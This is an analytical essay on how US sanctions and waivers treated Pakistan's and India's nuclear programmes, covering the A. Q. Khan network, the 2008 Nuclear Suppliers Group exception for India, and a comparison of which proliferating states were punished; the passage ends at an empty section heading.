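India defeated Pakistan in a war in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan set out to build a bomb. Its most important technology came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Khan took the designs home in the mid-1970s and ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. According to *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019), the United States had been working with those three governments since 1960 to keep the technology secret.

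Four American laws came to apply to Pakistan. The Symington Amendment dealt with enrichment and the Glenn Amendment with nuclear tests. In August 1985 Congress added the Solarz Amendment, aimed at governments whose agents try to smuggle bomb-related goods out of the United States, and the Pressler Amendment, which covered only Pakistan. The Pressler Amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

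The table lists the main decisions alongside events in Afghanistan. Most of the figures come from *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (Gupta 2002), a briefing for Congress.

| Date | American decision | Money | Afghanistan at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Carter stops aid under the Symington Amendment | | Before the Soviet invasion |
| 1980 | Carter offers new aid, and Pakistan refuses it | $400 million | Soviet troops have just arrived |
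| 1981 | Reagan agrees an aid package, and Congress allows a waiver of the Symington Amendment | $3.2 billion over five years | Soviet occupation |
| 1986 | Reagan agrees a second package | $4 billion over six years | Soviet occupation |
| October 1990 | George H. W. Bush does not certify Pakistan, and most aid stops | F-16 fighters on order stay undelivered | Soviet troops have left |
| May 1998 | Clinton imposes sanctions under the Glenn Amendment | | Civil war, no American troops |
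| September 2001 | George W. Bush waives the nuclear sanctions | Over $1 billion in new aid | The United States is about to invade |

Some officials wanted to relax the pressure on Pakistan before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In a June 1979 cable, included in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, the State Department concluded that its efforts to stop the spread of nuclear technology to South Asia had "reached a dead end". It proposed lifting the new sanctions as part of a bargain to prevent a Pakistani test. The invasion that December decided the question, and in January 1980 Defence Secretary Harold Brown told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being.

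Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed Carter's offer as "peanuts" and got eight times as much from Reagan. In return, Pakistan passed American weapons to the Afghan mujahidin fighters. Reagan's officials also argued that the aid would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because Pakistan might feel safe without a bomb if it had enough conventional arms. The Reagan administration sold Pakistan 40 F-16s, and Congress required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear device. The State Department's intelligence bureau had warned in March 1981 that Pakistan would not give up its nuclear weapons programme, and by then the realistic American aim was to prevent a test.

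### What officials knew and what Reagan certified

In June 1981 the same bureau judged that Pakistan could probably already build a working device, though Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test before 1983. The following spring American officials found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres, which have little use except in a bomb. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in July 1982. Zia denied everything, and Walters reported that Zia was either ignorant of the facts or the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. In November Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises.

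Reagan responded by setting limits for Zia. In December 1982 he told Zia not to assemble or test a device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or separate plutonium outside them. In September 1984 he added that Pakistan should not enrich uranium above 5 per cent. The administration debated whether to enforce these limits (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*), but Reagan did not enforce them.

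The wording of the Pressler Amendment made certification easier. Senator John Glenn and others had wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon, which he could not honestly have done. The White House and its allies in Congress got a version that required him to certify only that Pakistan did not possess one. The amendment also did not specify whether a bomb kept in separate parts counted. A 1994 law on nuclear sanctions covered any device "whether assembled or disassembled", but that wording applied only to the 1994 law.

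In December 1985, four months after Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency reported a source's claim that Pakistan had produced an atomic weapon with Chinese help. The agency was still trying to confirm it. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, warned the White House that Zia had "lied to us again" (Adelman 1986, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Programs and US Security Assistance*). He reported that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for one or more bombs, and recommended making Zia choose between enrichment and American aid.

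The State Department's briefing for the Pakistani prime minister's visit that July estimated that Kahuta, at full capacity, could supply several bombs a year. It still concluded that Pakistan did not possess a device, and Reagan certified this in October. A newspaper report from the time, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, cited intelligence that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress towards a weapon.

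The statement about possession may have been narrowly true, since a state can have bomb material without having a bomb. The certificate also required Reagan to state that aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb. That claim is harder to defend, because by 1986 five years of aid had coincided with steady progress towards one.

In July 1987 American customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges and beryllium for bombs. A more senior agent, Inam ul-Haq, left the country before he could be arrested. In August Michael Armacost of the State Department told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia laughed this off. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), Armacost also said that before the arrest the department had alerted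 Pakistan to an urgent problem. Some journalists suspect that the department tipped off Pakistan's agents, but the records released so far don't settle this.

On 17 December 1987, a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and attempted illegal export. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Four weeks later, the White House invoked the Solarz Amendment over the case and immediately waived it, citing American strategic interests. Congress had shown its unease by letting the Symington waiver lapse that autumn, which briefly halted new aid. It then renewed the waiver for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan wanted.

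### From the cut-off of 1990 to the waiver of 2001

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan once more that October, but declined to a year later. Norman Wulf, the arms control agency's acting director, had already warned in December 1987 that unless Pakistan showed nuclear restraint, the United States was unlikely to maintain a close relationship with it after the Afghan war.

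The end of the war may not be the whole explanation. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Bush stopped certifying because he had concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, and the programme may have reached a new stage in 1990. But in 1987, when Washington needed Pakistan, Reagan had certified it despite evidence of weapons-grade uranium, a conviction for smuggling and a record of broken promises. It seems unlikely that Reagan would have stopped the aid on the evidence Bush had in 1990.

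The cut-off ended all military aid and most economic aid, and the United States withheld dozens of F-16s that Pakistan had ordered and partly paid for. The Brown Amendment of 1995 restored most economic aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). It also released $368 million of military equipment, but not the F-16s, according to Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan*. In December 1998, Washington agreed to pay Pakistan $324.6 million in compensation for the jets and to send $140 million in goods.

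Pakistan answered India's tests of May 1998 with its own, and Clinton imposed the Glenn sanctions on both countries. Grimmett (2001), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, explains that the law had no provision for ending the sanctions, so Congress had to pass new laws to loosen them. It first exempted agricultural credits, on 14 July, which let American farmers compete for a Pakistani tender for 365,000 tonnes of wheat that closed the next day. Pakistan owed about $30 billion abroad, and American officials chose to abstain on an IMF loan to the country rather than vote against it. The sanctions still hurt Pakistan more than India, whose economy was larger and stronger.

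In October 1999 Congress let the president waive the sanctions indefinitely. Clinton gave India a broad waiver but Pakistan only a narrow one, because General Pervez Musharraf had just seized power there and a separate law cut off aid after coups. By August 2001 George W. Bush was reviewing the sanctions, mainly to help India. Senator Joseph Biden urged him to lift India's. Biden saw a case for lifting Pakistan's too, but only after Washington had resolved its concerns about missile technology Pakistan was getting from China.

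Washington dropped that condition after the attacks of 11 September. Musharraf offered his cooperation on 13 September, and on 22 September Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan. Secretary of State Colin Powell said this showed that "we will stand by our friends who stand by us" (quoted in *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan*, 2001). In October Congress let Bush waive the coup sanctions too. But he kept penalties on some Pakistani missile organisations, including the National Development Complex, which Washington had sanctioned in September. The Congressional Research Service (2005) put direct American aid at about $3.4 billion for 2002 to 2006, almost half of it for security.

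Friendship with Washington explains these decisions better than Pakistan's power to retaliate does. Washington was lenient in the 1980s, when Pakistan had at most a few devices, and punished Pakistan in the 1990s, when it had more. If Washington had been holding back for fear of Pakistan's bomb, we would expect it to have become more lenient as the arsenal grew.

### What the Khan network sold

While Washington was stopping and restarting aid, Khan began selling the technology he had acquired. His laboratory was replacing its early centrifuges, which left a stock of used ones, and he already knew which foreign companies would supply parts without asking many questions. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled many of the deals. Engineers in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa supplied equipment. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts but said it believed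 they were for the oil and gas industry.

| Customer | Period | What the network supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 and the mid-1990s | Centrifuge drawings and samples; later, parts for about 500 machines and drawings of a better model |
| North Korea | From the 1990s | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, a flow meter, special oils and coaching, by Musharraf's account |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | Centrifuges and parts for a plant it never finished, uranium gas and a bomb design |

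Iran got the most from the sales. Most of the centrifuges it had installed by 2013 were copies of the older Pakistani model. Libya got a bomb design that China had apparently given to Pakistan. In October 1982, Walters had shown Zia drawings of Chinese-influenced bomb designs, and Zia had given his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not build a weapon.

The North Korean deal is the most disputed. Pakistan got medium-range missiles from North Korea in the 1990s, and many American officials suspected that it paid for them with centrifuges. Pakistan says it paid in cash. American sanctions may have encouraged the missile purchases, because Pakistan could no longer count on the F-16s to carry its bombs.

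Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, later said that he had tipped off the CIA about the centrifuge parts seized on the *BBC China* in October 2003. In Iran that year, IAEA inspectors found centrifuges that resembled Urenco's, and Iran gave them the names of middlemen. That September the CIA's director, George Tenet, showed Musharraf drawings of Pakistani centrifuges that Khan had sold. After Libya decided to disarm, investigators obtained the equipment itself, along with the bomb design.

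### Confession, pardon and a new status

Musharraf removed Khan as a government adviser on 31 January 2004. On 4 February Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television and said that no one in the government had authorised his sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but confined him to his house, where he stayed until a court freed him in 2009. In 2008 Khan told reporters that he had confessed under pressure.

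Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question Khan directly. Its officials passed on written questions and returned his answers. In 2005 they gave the IAEA old centrifuge parts to test, which helped confirm that much of the highly enriched uranium found on Iranian equipment had come from Pakistan with the machines. Without direct access to Khan, investigators could not establish the full list of his customers or what he had sold them. Swiss investigators later found plans for a smaller and more advanced bomb on computers belonging to the Tinner family, and nobody has shown publicly whether any customer received them.

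On 18 March 2004, six weeks after the pardon, Powell announced in Islamabad that Pakistan would become a major non-NATO ally, and Bush made it official in June. The status gives a country easier access to surplus American weapons and to financing for arms purchases, but does not commit the United States to defend it.

American officials said they had no evidence that Pakistan's leaders had approved the sales, but there is evidence that Khan had help from the state. In December 1987 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the network buying parts for Pakistan "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". That network was buying for Pakistan's own bomb, which was national policy, so the finding doesn't show that the state also approved sales to Libya. Khan claimed in 2008 that army officers had supervised a shipment of centrifuges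 to North Korea, but he had an obvious reason to share the blame. The army guarded his laboratory, so its officers were either involved in the sales or failed badly in their duty.

Washington also had a legal reason to accept that Khan had acted alone. Grimmett explains that under the 1999 law, a waiver lapses if the country commits a new act that the Glenn Amendment penalises. The amendment covers governments that knowingly pass on bomb designs, and Libya appears to have received its design after the waivers of September 2001. If Washington had blamed Pakistan's government for that sale, Bush might have had to restore the sanctions or ask Congress for another exemption.

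### The American defence and its critics

Defenders of American policy argue first that the United States needed Pakistan because of Afghanistan. Pakistan was the main route for weapons to the mujahidin in the 1980s and for supplies to American troops after 2001, and no other neighbour could have replaced it. Australian and British diplomats suggested in 1986 that if Washington ended its aid, Pakistan would make a deal over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow. American officials feared that a quarrel with Zia would weaken Reagan's bargaining position just as the Soviet Union was looking for a way out of the war.

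The risk of instability is another defence of the 2004 decisions. Musharraf had survived two assassination attempts in December 2003, and Khan was a national hero for building the bomb. A public trial, or sanctions that weakened the government, might have left someone worse in control of the arsenal. Musharraf's cooperation also helped close Khan's network, which arguably did more for American security than punishing Khan would have.

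Critics reply that the United States paid for restraint and did not get it. Mother Jones (2007) reported the argument of Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, journalists who wrote the book *Deception* about the affair, that the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon allowed Pakistan's programme to stay on track throughout the 1980s. Adelman thought that real pressure might have persuaded Zia that American aid and arms sales were worth more to him than enrichment. The administration never tried such pressure, so nobody knows whether he was right.

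The years of sanctions suggest that pressure had limits. Pakistan kept its bomb through eleven years without American military aid, and Khan made his later sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya during those years. But by 1990 Pakistan could already build a bomb, so it had more to give up. Pressure would have had a better chance in the early 1980s, when Kahuta had not yet produced enough uranium for a bomb and Pakistan badly needed American arms.

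The argument from instability is stronger for 2004 than for the 1980s, because by 2004 Pakistan had an arsenal to lose. But it cannot justify everything done in its name. Washington could have spared Musharraf sanctions and still made the new status depend on private interviews with Khan. By announcing the status in March, it gave up leverage it could have used to get those interviews.

### American policy since 2024

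The United States no longer seriously demands that Pakistan disarm. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated that Pakistan had about 170 warheads at the start of 2025, and American concern has shifted to the security of those warheads and the range of Pakistan's missiles. In December 2024 the Biden administration again sanctioned the National Development Complex, along with three private companies. Pakistan accused Washington of "double standards" for waiving its rules on advanced military technology for other countries (TRT World's *Pakistan denounces US sanctions on missile programme as 'discriminatory'*).

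In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, listed Pakistan with Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as countries developing missiles that could reach the United States. Pakistan's longest-range missile in service, the Shaheen-III, can fly 2,750 kilometres, about a quarter of the distance to the United States. NDTV's *The Theories Behind Why Pak's Rumoured Ballistic Missile Worries US* cites American officials who think Pakistan is several years to a decade away from a working long-range missile. Pakistan denies wanting one and says its weapons are aimed only at India. It also accuses India of developing a missile with a range of over 12,000 kilometres (Indian Defense News' *Pak Claims India Pursuing 12,000km Range Intercontinental Missile* (2026)). Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani nuclear scholar, called the American assessment worst-case speculation.

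The analysts Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi argued in June 2025 that Pakistan already has enough weapons to deter India, so an intercontinental missile would be meant to deter the United States from attacking Pakistan's arsenal or fighting on India's side. If they are right, Pakistan does not trust American tolerance to last, and its experience since 1979 gives it good reason not to.

Pakistan is useful to the United States again, for now. In December 2025 the Trump administration told Congress it planned to sell Pakistan $686 million of upgrades and support for its F-16s. In April 2026, a month after Gabbard's warning, Islamabad hosted talks between the United States and Iran, whose enrichment programme began with Pakistani centrifuges.

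## India: from sanctions to an exception in the rules

India obtained a more durable exemption than Pakistan, whose waivers lasted only while American presidents needed Pakistan. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks before Pakistan did, and the United States imposed sanctions on both. Ten years later, the governments that export nuclear technology changed their rules so that they could sell India reactors and uranium, even though India had not joined the NPT or given up any weapons.

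### The 1974 test and the suppliers' rules

The United States helped start India's nuclear industry. From the mid-1950s it trained Indian scientists, and it later built two power reactors at Tarapur. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, which ran on American heavy water. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2012), a report for Congress, traces the plutonium in India's first nuclear device to CIRUS. India exploded that device in Rajasthan on 18 May 1974 and called the test "peaceful". The United States had told India that the terms of American supply ruled out even peaceful explosions, but India had not accepted this.

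India had refused to sign the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, so the test broke no treaty. But it showed that a buyer could turn civilian technology into a bomb. In 1975 the United States responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments agree by consensus on voluntary rules for nuclear sales. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, with an exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons plants to inspectors.

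Congress had already written the same condition into American law in 1978. The law also cut off exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, a category that includes India, if it exploded a device from then on. President Carter still sent two more shipments of uranium to Tarapur after the American nuclear regulator refused a licence. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate fell two votes short. American uranium exports to India ended after 1980. France, China and Russia then fuelled Tarapur in turn, so India kept the reactors running.

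### The 1998 tests and a short punishment

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. In a letter to President Clinton, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified the tests by citing the nuclear-armed state on India's border, meaning China, and that country's help for Pakistan. Clinton stopped most American aid, barred American banks from lending to the Indian government and opposed World Bank loans for anything beyond basic needs. Japan, India's largest donor, suspended new loans.

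The sanctions cost India little. American aid was tiny compared with the Indian economy, which still grew by about 6 per cent that year. In August India raised over $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Clinton eased the limits on bank lending and trade finance in November, six months after the tests, and George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001. American negotiators had asked India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop making material for weapons and limit its missiles. India had done none of these when the sanctions ended.

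### How the exception came about

On 18 July 2005, Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for full cooperation on civil nuclear energy. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to persuade other suppliers to change their rules. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civil ones under safeguards.

The two governments agreed on the separation plan in March 2006. India had 22 power reactors running or under construction, six of them already under safeguards. The plan placed eight more, all Indian-built, under safeguards by 2014, bringing the total to 14. India decided which reactors counted as civil. It kept some facilities off the list only because they stood near military ones, and the eight reactors it left outside safeguards continued to supply the public electricity grid.

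Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006. The House had approved its own version in July by 359 votes to 68, and the Senate another in November by 85 to 12. The act let the president waive both the requirement for safeguards on all facilities and the penalty for the 1998 tests once India and other governments had met seven conditions. These included a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a consensus decision by the suppliers. The act did not waive the penalty for any future test.

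In July 2007 the two governments settled the text of their bilateral agreement, which was vague about what would happen if India tested again. Washington promised to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel and to help find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. A spokesman for Singh's party said the reserve would keep reactors running even if a test led other countries to cut India off. The State Department told Congress that the promises would not protect India from the consequences of a test. The two sides read the same text differently, much as Washington and Israel had with the word "introduce" in 1968.

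Opposition in India then delayed the deal for most of a year. Singh's government depended on Communist and other left-wing parties, which argued that the deal would tie India to Washington. They withdrew their support in July 2008, and Singh narrowly survived a confidence vote on 22 July. The IAEA's Board approved India's safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August. The preamble allows India to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops arriving. Critics feared this would let India remove reactors from inspection. ElBaradei, still head of the agency, replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination overrode the preamble.

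The suppliers were harder to persuade. Their first meeting, in August, ended without agreement. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had proposed amendments, and several governments wanted supplies to stop automatically if India tested again. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated that India would continue its voluntary halt to testing. Several governments said this helped persuade them, although he had promised nothing new. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that opposed the deal.

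The group adopted the waiver on 6 September. The published text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, allows members to sell to India's safeguarded civil facilities and lists India's halt to testing among the commitments on which the decision is based. It has no clause ending the waiver if India tests. New Zealand announced that a test would make the waiver void, but a collective decision to cut India off would need consensus, so one friendly supplier could block it. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream".

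Congress set aside its usual waiting period and approved the agreement within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It took effect on 6 December 2008.

### What India gave and what it kept

| Subject | What India agreed to | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 | Eight outside safeguards, and the right to classify future reactors |
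| Other plants | Safeguards on some fuel plants; closure of CIRUS in 2010 | Dhruva, a reactor that makes plutonium for weapons; fast breeder reactors; enrichment plants; most plants that separate plutonium |
| Inspectors' powers | An Additional Protocol, which in most countries widens inspectors' access | A version that requires only reports on nuclear exports |
| Nuclear tests | A continued voluntary halt | The freedom to test, since it did not sign the test ban treaty |
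| Material for weapons | Support for negotiating a worldwide ban on producing it | Continued production in the meantime |

India also promised not to sell enrichment or plutonium separation technology to countries without it, and to follow the suppliers' export rules. These were largely its existing policies, and the Indian embassy in Washington described every promise except the one on safeguards as a restatement. The safeguards on eight more reactors were a real concession, but they did not limit the weapons programme, and India needed them anyway to buy foreign fuel for those reactors.

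Washington also wanted India's help against Iran. In September 2005 India voted with the United States at the IAEA's Board to find Iran in non-compliance, though it said it disagreed with the finding. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, publicly warned that Congress would reject the nuclear deal if India did not support Washington on Iran. The following week India voted to report Iran to the Security Council. India, which had refused to join the NPT and kept its own weapons plants closed to inspectors, had helped report an NPT member for breaking its safeguards duties.

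### The case for the deal

Bush's officials argued that thirty years of refusing nuclear trade with India had not disarmed it, and that it would keep its bomb whatever suppliers did. In their view, the only question was whether India would also accept some of the rules. ElBaradei supported the deal on similar grounds, since he favoured any practical step that put more facilities under safeguards.

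Supporters also pointed to India's record on exports. India had no counterpart to the Khan network, which sold centrifuges to Libya and Iran. But in 2004 the United States imposed sanctions on two Indian nuclear scientists over dealings with Iran, and lifted them from one the next year. A Washington research institute also found that India had revealed details of centrifuge parts in public calls for bids. Kerr still concludes that most of the evidence shows restraint.

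The strategic argument for the deal was that India, a large democracy wary of China, was worth courting. Nicholas Burns, the State Department official who negotiated it, told senators that India had made nuclear cooperation the central issue in the new partnership. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, also wanted better relations but suggested supporting a permanent Security Council seat for India instead. Burns acknowledged the unequal treatment, saying that double standards "happen all the time" and that friendly democracies that obey the law could expect better treatment than authoritarian governments that break it.

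The phrase "obey the law" only partly fits India, which had broken no treaty but had used a reactor and heavy water supplied for peaceful purposes to make its first bomb.

### The case against it

The Carnegie Endowment had argued in its 2005 study, before the deal, that nuclear trade with India would reward it for building the bomb. Argentina, Brazil, Japan, South Africa and others had joined the NPT on the understanding that only states without nuclear weapons would get this trade. South Africa had dismantled bombs it had already built. If India could have both the bomb and the trade, these countries had given up the option of nuclear weapons and received nothing that India lacked.

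George Perkovich, a specialist on India's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2006 that Russia and China would seek similar exceptions for their own friends. He also thought governments friendly to Washington, such as Egypt's, might conclude that it would not press them hard if they kept their nuclear options open. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the suppliers' decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

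Other critics thought Washington had asked for too little. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told Congress that several Indian pledges only reaffirmed existing positions. The obvious further demand was that India stop producing weapons material, as four of the five recognised nuclear powers had formally done. Bush's negotiators said they would not insist on this, and Singh told parliament that India would not accept it. Washington did not try bargaining harder, though it might have won more because India wanted the deal badly.

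The most specific objection was that India could buy foreign fuel for its civil reactors and save its domestic uranium for bombs. India had little uranium of its own, and its power reactors competed with its weapons programme for that supply. In December 2005, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam urged the government to classify as many reactors as possible as civil, run them on imported uranium and keep Indian uranium for making weapons-grade plutonium.

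The waiver probably did not violate the NPT, although WILPF claimed that it did. The treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other states make weapons, but it does not explicitly ban safeguarded trade with states that have not joined. Its negotiators knew that such a state could import fuel and save its own uranium for bombs. Congress paid less attention to this in the late 1960s because it wanted to keep supplying Japan and West Germany, which had not yet joined. The waiver did contradict a principle that the treaty's members adopted in 1995 and repeated in 2000, that states outside the treaty should not get the same nuclear trade as members in good standing.

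### Reactors that did not arrive

In September 2008 India told Washington that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactor capacity, more than twice what all its nuclear plants could then produce. By 2026 no American company had built any of these reactors. Takshashila Institution's *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026), an Indian policy brief, confirms that the expected Western imports did not happen. France's Areva signed agreements for two reactors in 2010 but never started building them. The two large foreign reactors that India completed after the waiver, at Kudankulam, came from Russia under an agreement that predated the suppliers' 1992 rule, so they did not need the waiver.

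India's own accident law was a major reason. Parliament passed it in August 2010, when public anger over the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal was still strong. Most countries make the plant operator alone pay for a nuclear accident. The Indian law let the operator recover its costs from the supplier if faulty equipment caused the accident. According to *SHANTI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, this exposed suppliers to open-ended claims.

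India replaced its nuclear liability law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which also ended the state's monopoly on nuclear power. An operator can now recover costs from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or someone caused the harm deliberately. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), an Indian law firm, reports that the operator's maximum liability for the largest plants doubled to 30 billion rupees, roughly $330 million. The government covers further damage up to about $400 million. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian diplomat, told the German broadcaster DW that the reform removed the legal barriers that had kept American and French companies out. He said the remaining problems included licensing, financing and local-content rules.

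Cost may be a larger obstacle than the law. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047 and had under 9 in 2025. *Back in Play*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that sees openings for American firms, acknowledges that renewable power with storage is still cheaper than new nuclear plants in most cases.

The deal helped India much more with fuel. Kazakhstan, Russia and France soon supplied uranium, and in 2010 Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 test, signed an agreement that also covered uranium. India's reactors ran at about half their capacity in 2008, partly for lack of fuel, and at nearly 80 per cent in 2011.

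### Arsenal growth and the uranium question

Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that India had 80 to 100 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated about 172 in 2024, and its latest estimate, reported in The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026), is about 190. By these estimates, India has added roughly seven warheads a year since 2012. It has not tested a device since 1998.

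The arsenal has grown more slowly than the critics' argument would allow. India's heavy-water power reactors burn natural uranium, and by rough calculation the eight that it agreed to open to inspectors need about 250 tonnes a year. The same amount would fuel one similar reactor run to make weapons-grade plutonium, which requires frequent refuelling and wastes uranium. That reactor could make well over 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. Eastern Eye reports that the federation assumes 4 kilograms per warhead, so this would be enough for more than 25 warheads a year. Seven warheads need only 28 kilograms, close to what Dhruva alone can produce, and India also had older stocks.

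The deal did free uranium for weapons, as the critics said, but there is no sign that India has used it to build bombs much faster. The evidence is incomplete because inspectors cannot visit the eight reactors outside safeguards, and independent estimates of India's plutonium are based largely on what its known military reactors could have made. Those estimates put the stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 730 kilograms in early 2026, give or take 170.

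### The partnership with Washington and Pakistan's demands

The hoped-for partnership against China has partly materialised. India has bought over $20 billion of American arms since 2008 and joined the Quad, a group with the United States, Japan and Australia. But it kept buying Russian weapons and oil, and in August 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of that as a penalty for buying the oil. China's rivalry with India, which included a deadly border clash in 2020, would probably have pushed India towards Washington even without the nuclear deal.

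Pakistan objected to India's safeguards agreement at the IAEA and asked Washington for the same deal. The United States refused, and the Khan affair gave it a strong reason. China supplied Pakistan instead, as Perkovich had predicted. China had joined the suppliers' group in 2004 but claimed that an older agreement covered further sales to Pakistan. Between 2016 and 2022, four Chinese-built reactors started up in Pakistan, all under safeguards. Pakistan gained more foreign reactors in those years than India did, even though it had no waiver.

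In 2009 Pakistan also blocked talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on a worldwide ban on producing weapons material, which India had promised to support. It argued that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks and that the nuclear deal had made the imbalance worse. The conference needs consensus, so the talks have not started. India has therefore not had to give up anything to keep its promise, and both countries still produce the material.

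The United States has supported India's membership of the suppliers' group since 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. China insisted that the group first agree on a common standard for states outside the NPT, and neither country has been admitted.

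## What best explains who is punished and who is not

The United States has backed India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although India tested a bomb and kept its weapons. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, both closer friends, end their weapons programmes before they had a bomb. So friendship with Washington does not by itself explain who gets away with a weapons programme, and each of the other three explanations has a case that doesn't fit. The table compares ten states. Its columns on retaliation and progress describe each state at about the time the government that later acted or held back learned of its programme.

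| State | NPT status | Relation to the United States | Power to retaliate | Stage of the programme | What enforcers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Friend | Strong in its region, none against the United States | Reactor under construction (1960) | American visits until 1969, then no pressure |
| India | Never joined | Non-aligned, later a partner | Large army | One device tested (1974) | Export ban, sanctions in 1998, exception in 2008 |
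| Pakistan | Never joined | Needed ally in the 1980s and after 2001 | Moderate, none against the United States | Enrichment plant under construction (late 1970s) | Aid cut off and restored twice |
| Iraq | Member | Partner against Iran in the 1980s, then adversary | Weak, and at war with Iran | Reactor not yet running (1981) | Israeli raid, sanctions and inspections, invasion in 2003 |
| Libya | Member | Adversary until 2003 | Weak | Centrifuge parts, no working plant (2003) | Sanctions, then a disarmament deal |
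| Syria | Member | Adversary | Missiles and chemical weapons | Reactor not yet running (2007) | Israeli raid |
| Iran | Member | Adversary since 1979 | Missiles, armed allies, the Strait of Hormuz | Enrichment plant under construction (2002) | Sanctions, deal in 2015, bombing in 2025 and 2026 |
| North Korea | Member until 2003 | Adversary | Artillery in range of Seoul | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs (1994) | Freeze, then sanctions, no attack |
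| South Korea | Joined in 1975, during its programme | Ally | None against the United States | Buying a plutonium separation plant (1975) | American pressure ended the programme |
| Taiwan | Member from 1970 | Ally, then arms customer | None against the United States | Research reactor running, small laboratory (1976) | American pressure ended the programme |

### Power to retaliate, and timing

Weakness alone does not explain who is punished. Israel, India and Pakistan all got the bomb, though none of them was a great power when it armed. Israel is the clearest counterexample. In 1969 Israel, like Taiwan, relied on Washington for jets and could not harm the United States militarily. But Nixon let Israel keep its weapons, while his successors forced Taiwan to stop its weapons program.

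A state's power to retaliate explains whether it is attacked better than it explains whether it is sanctioned. North Korea's artillery and nuclear warheads have deterred air strikes, but they did not stop the Security Council from imposing some of the harshest sanctions in its history. No government has started a war to destroy the nuclear programme of a state that already had usable nuclear weapons. Conventional weapons protect a state less reliably, as the attack on Iran in 2026 showed.

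The timing of discovery is a weaker explanation. Washington knew about Dimona seven years before Israel assembled its first devices, and it cut off Pakistan's aid over enrichment before Pakistan had enough uranium for a bomb. Early discovery made the reactors in Iraq and Syria easy targets, but it gave enforcers the same chance to strike in states they did not attack.

### The argument from treaty status

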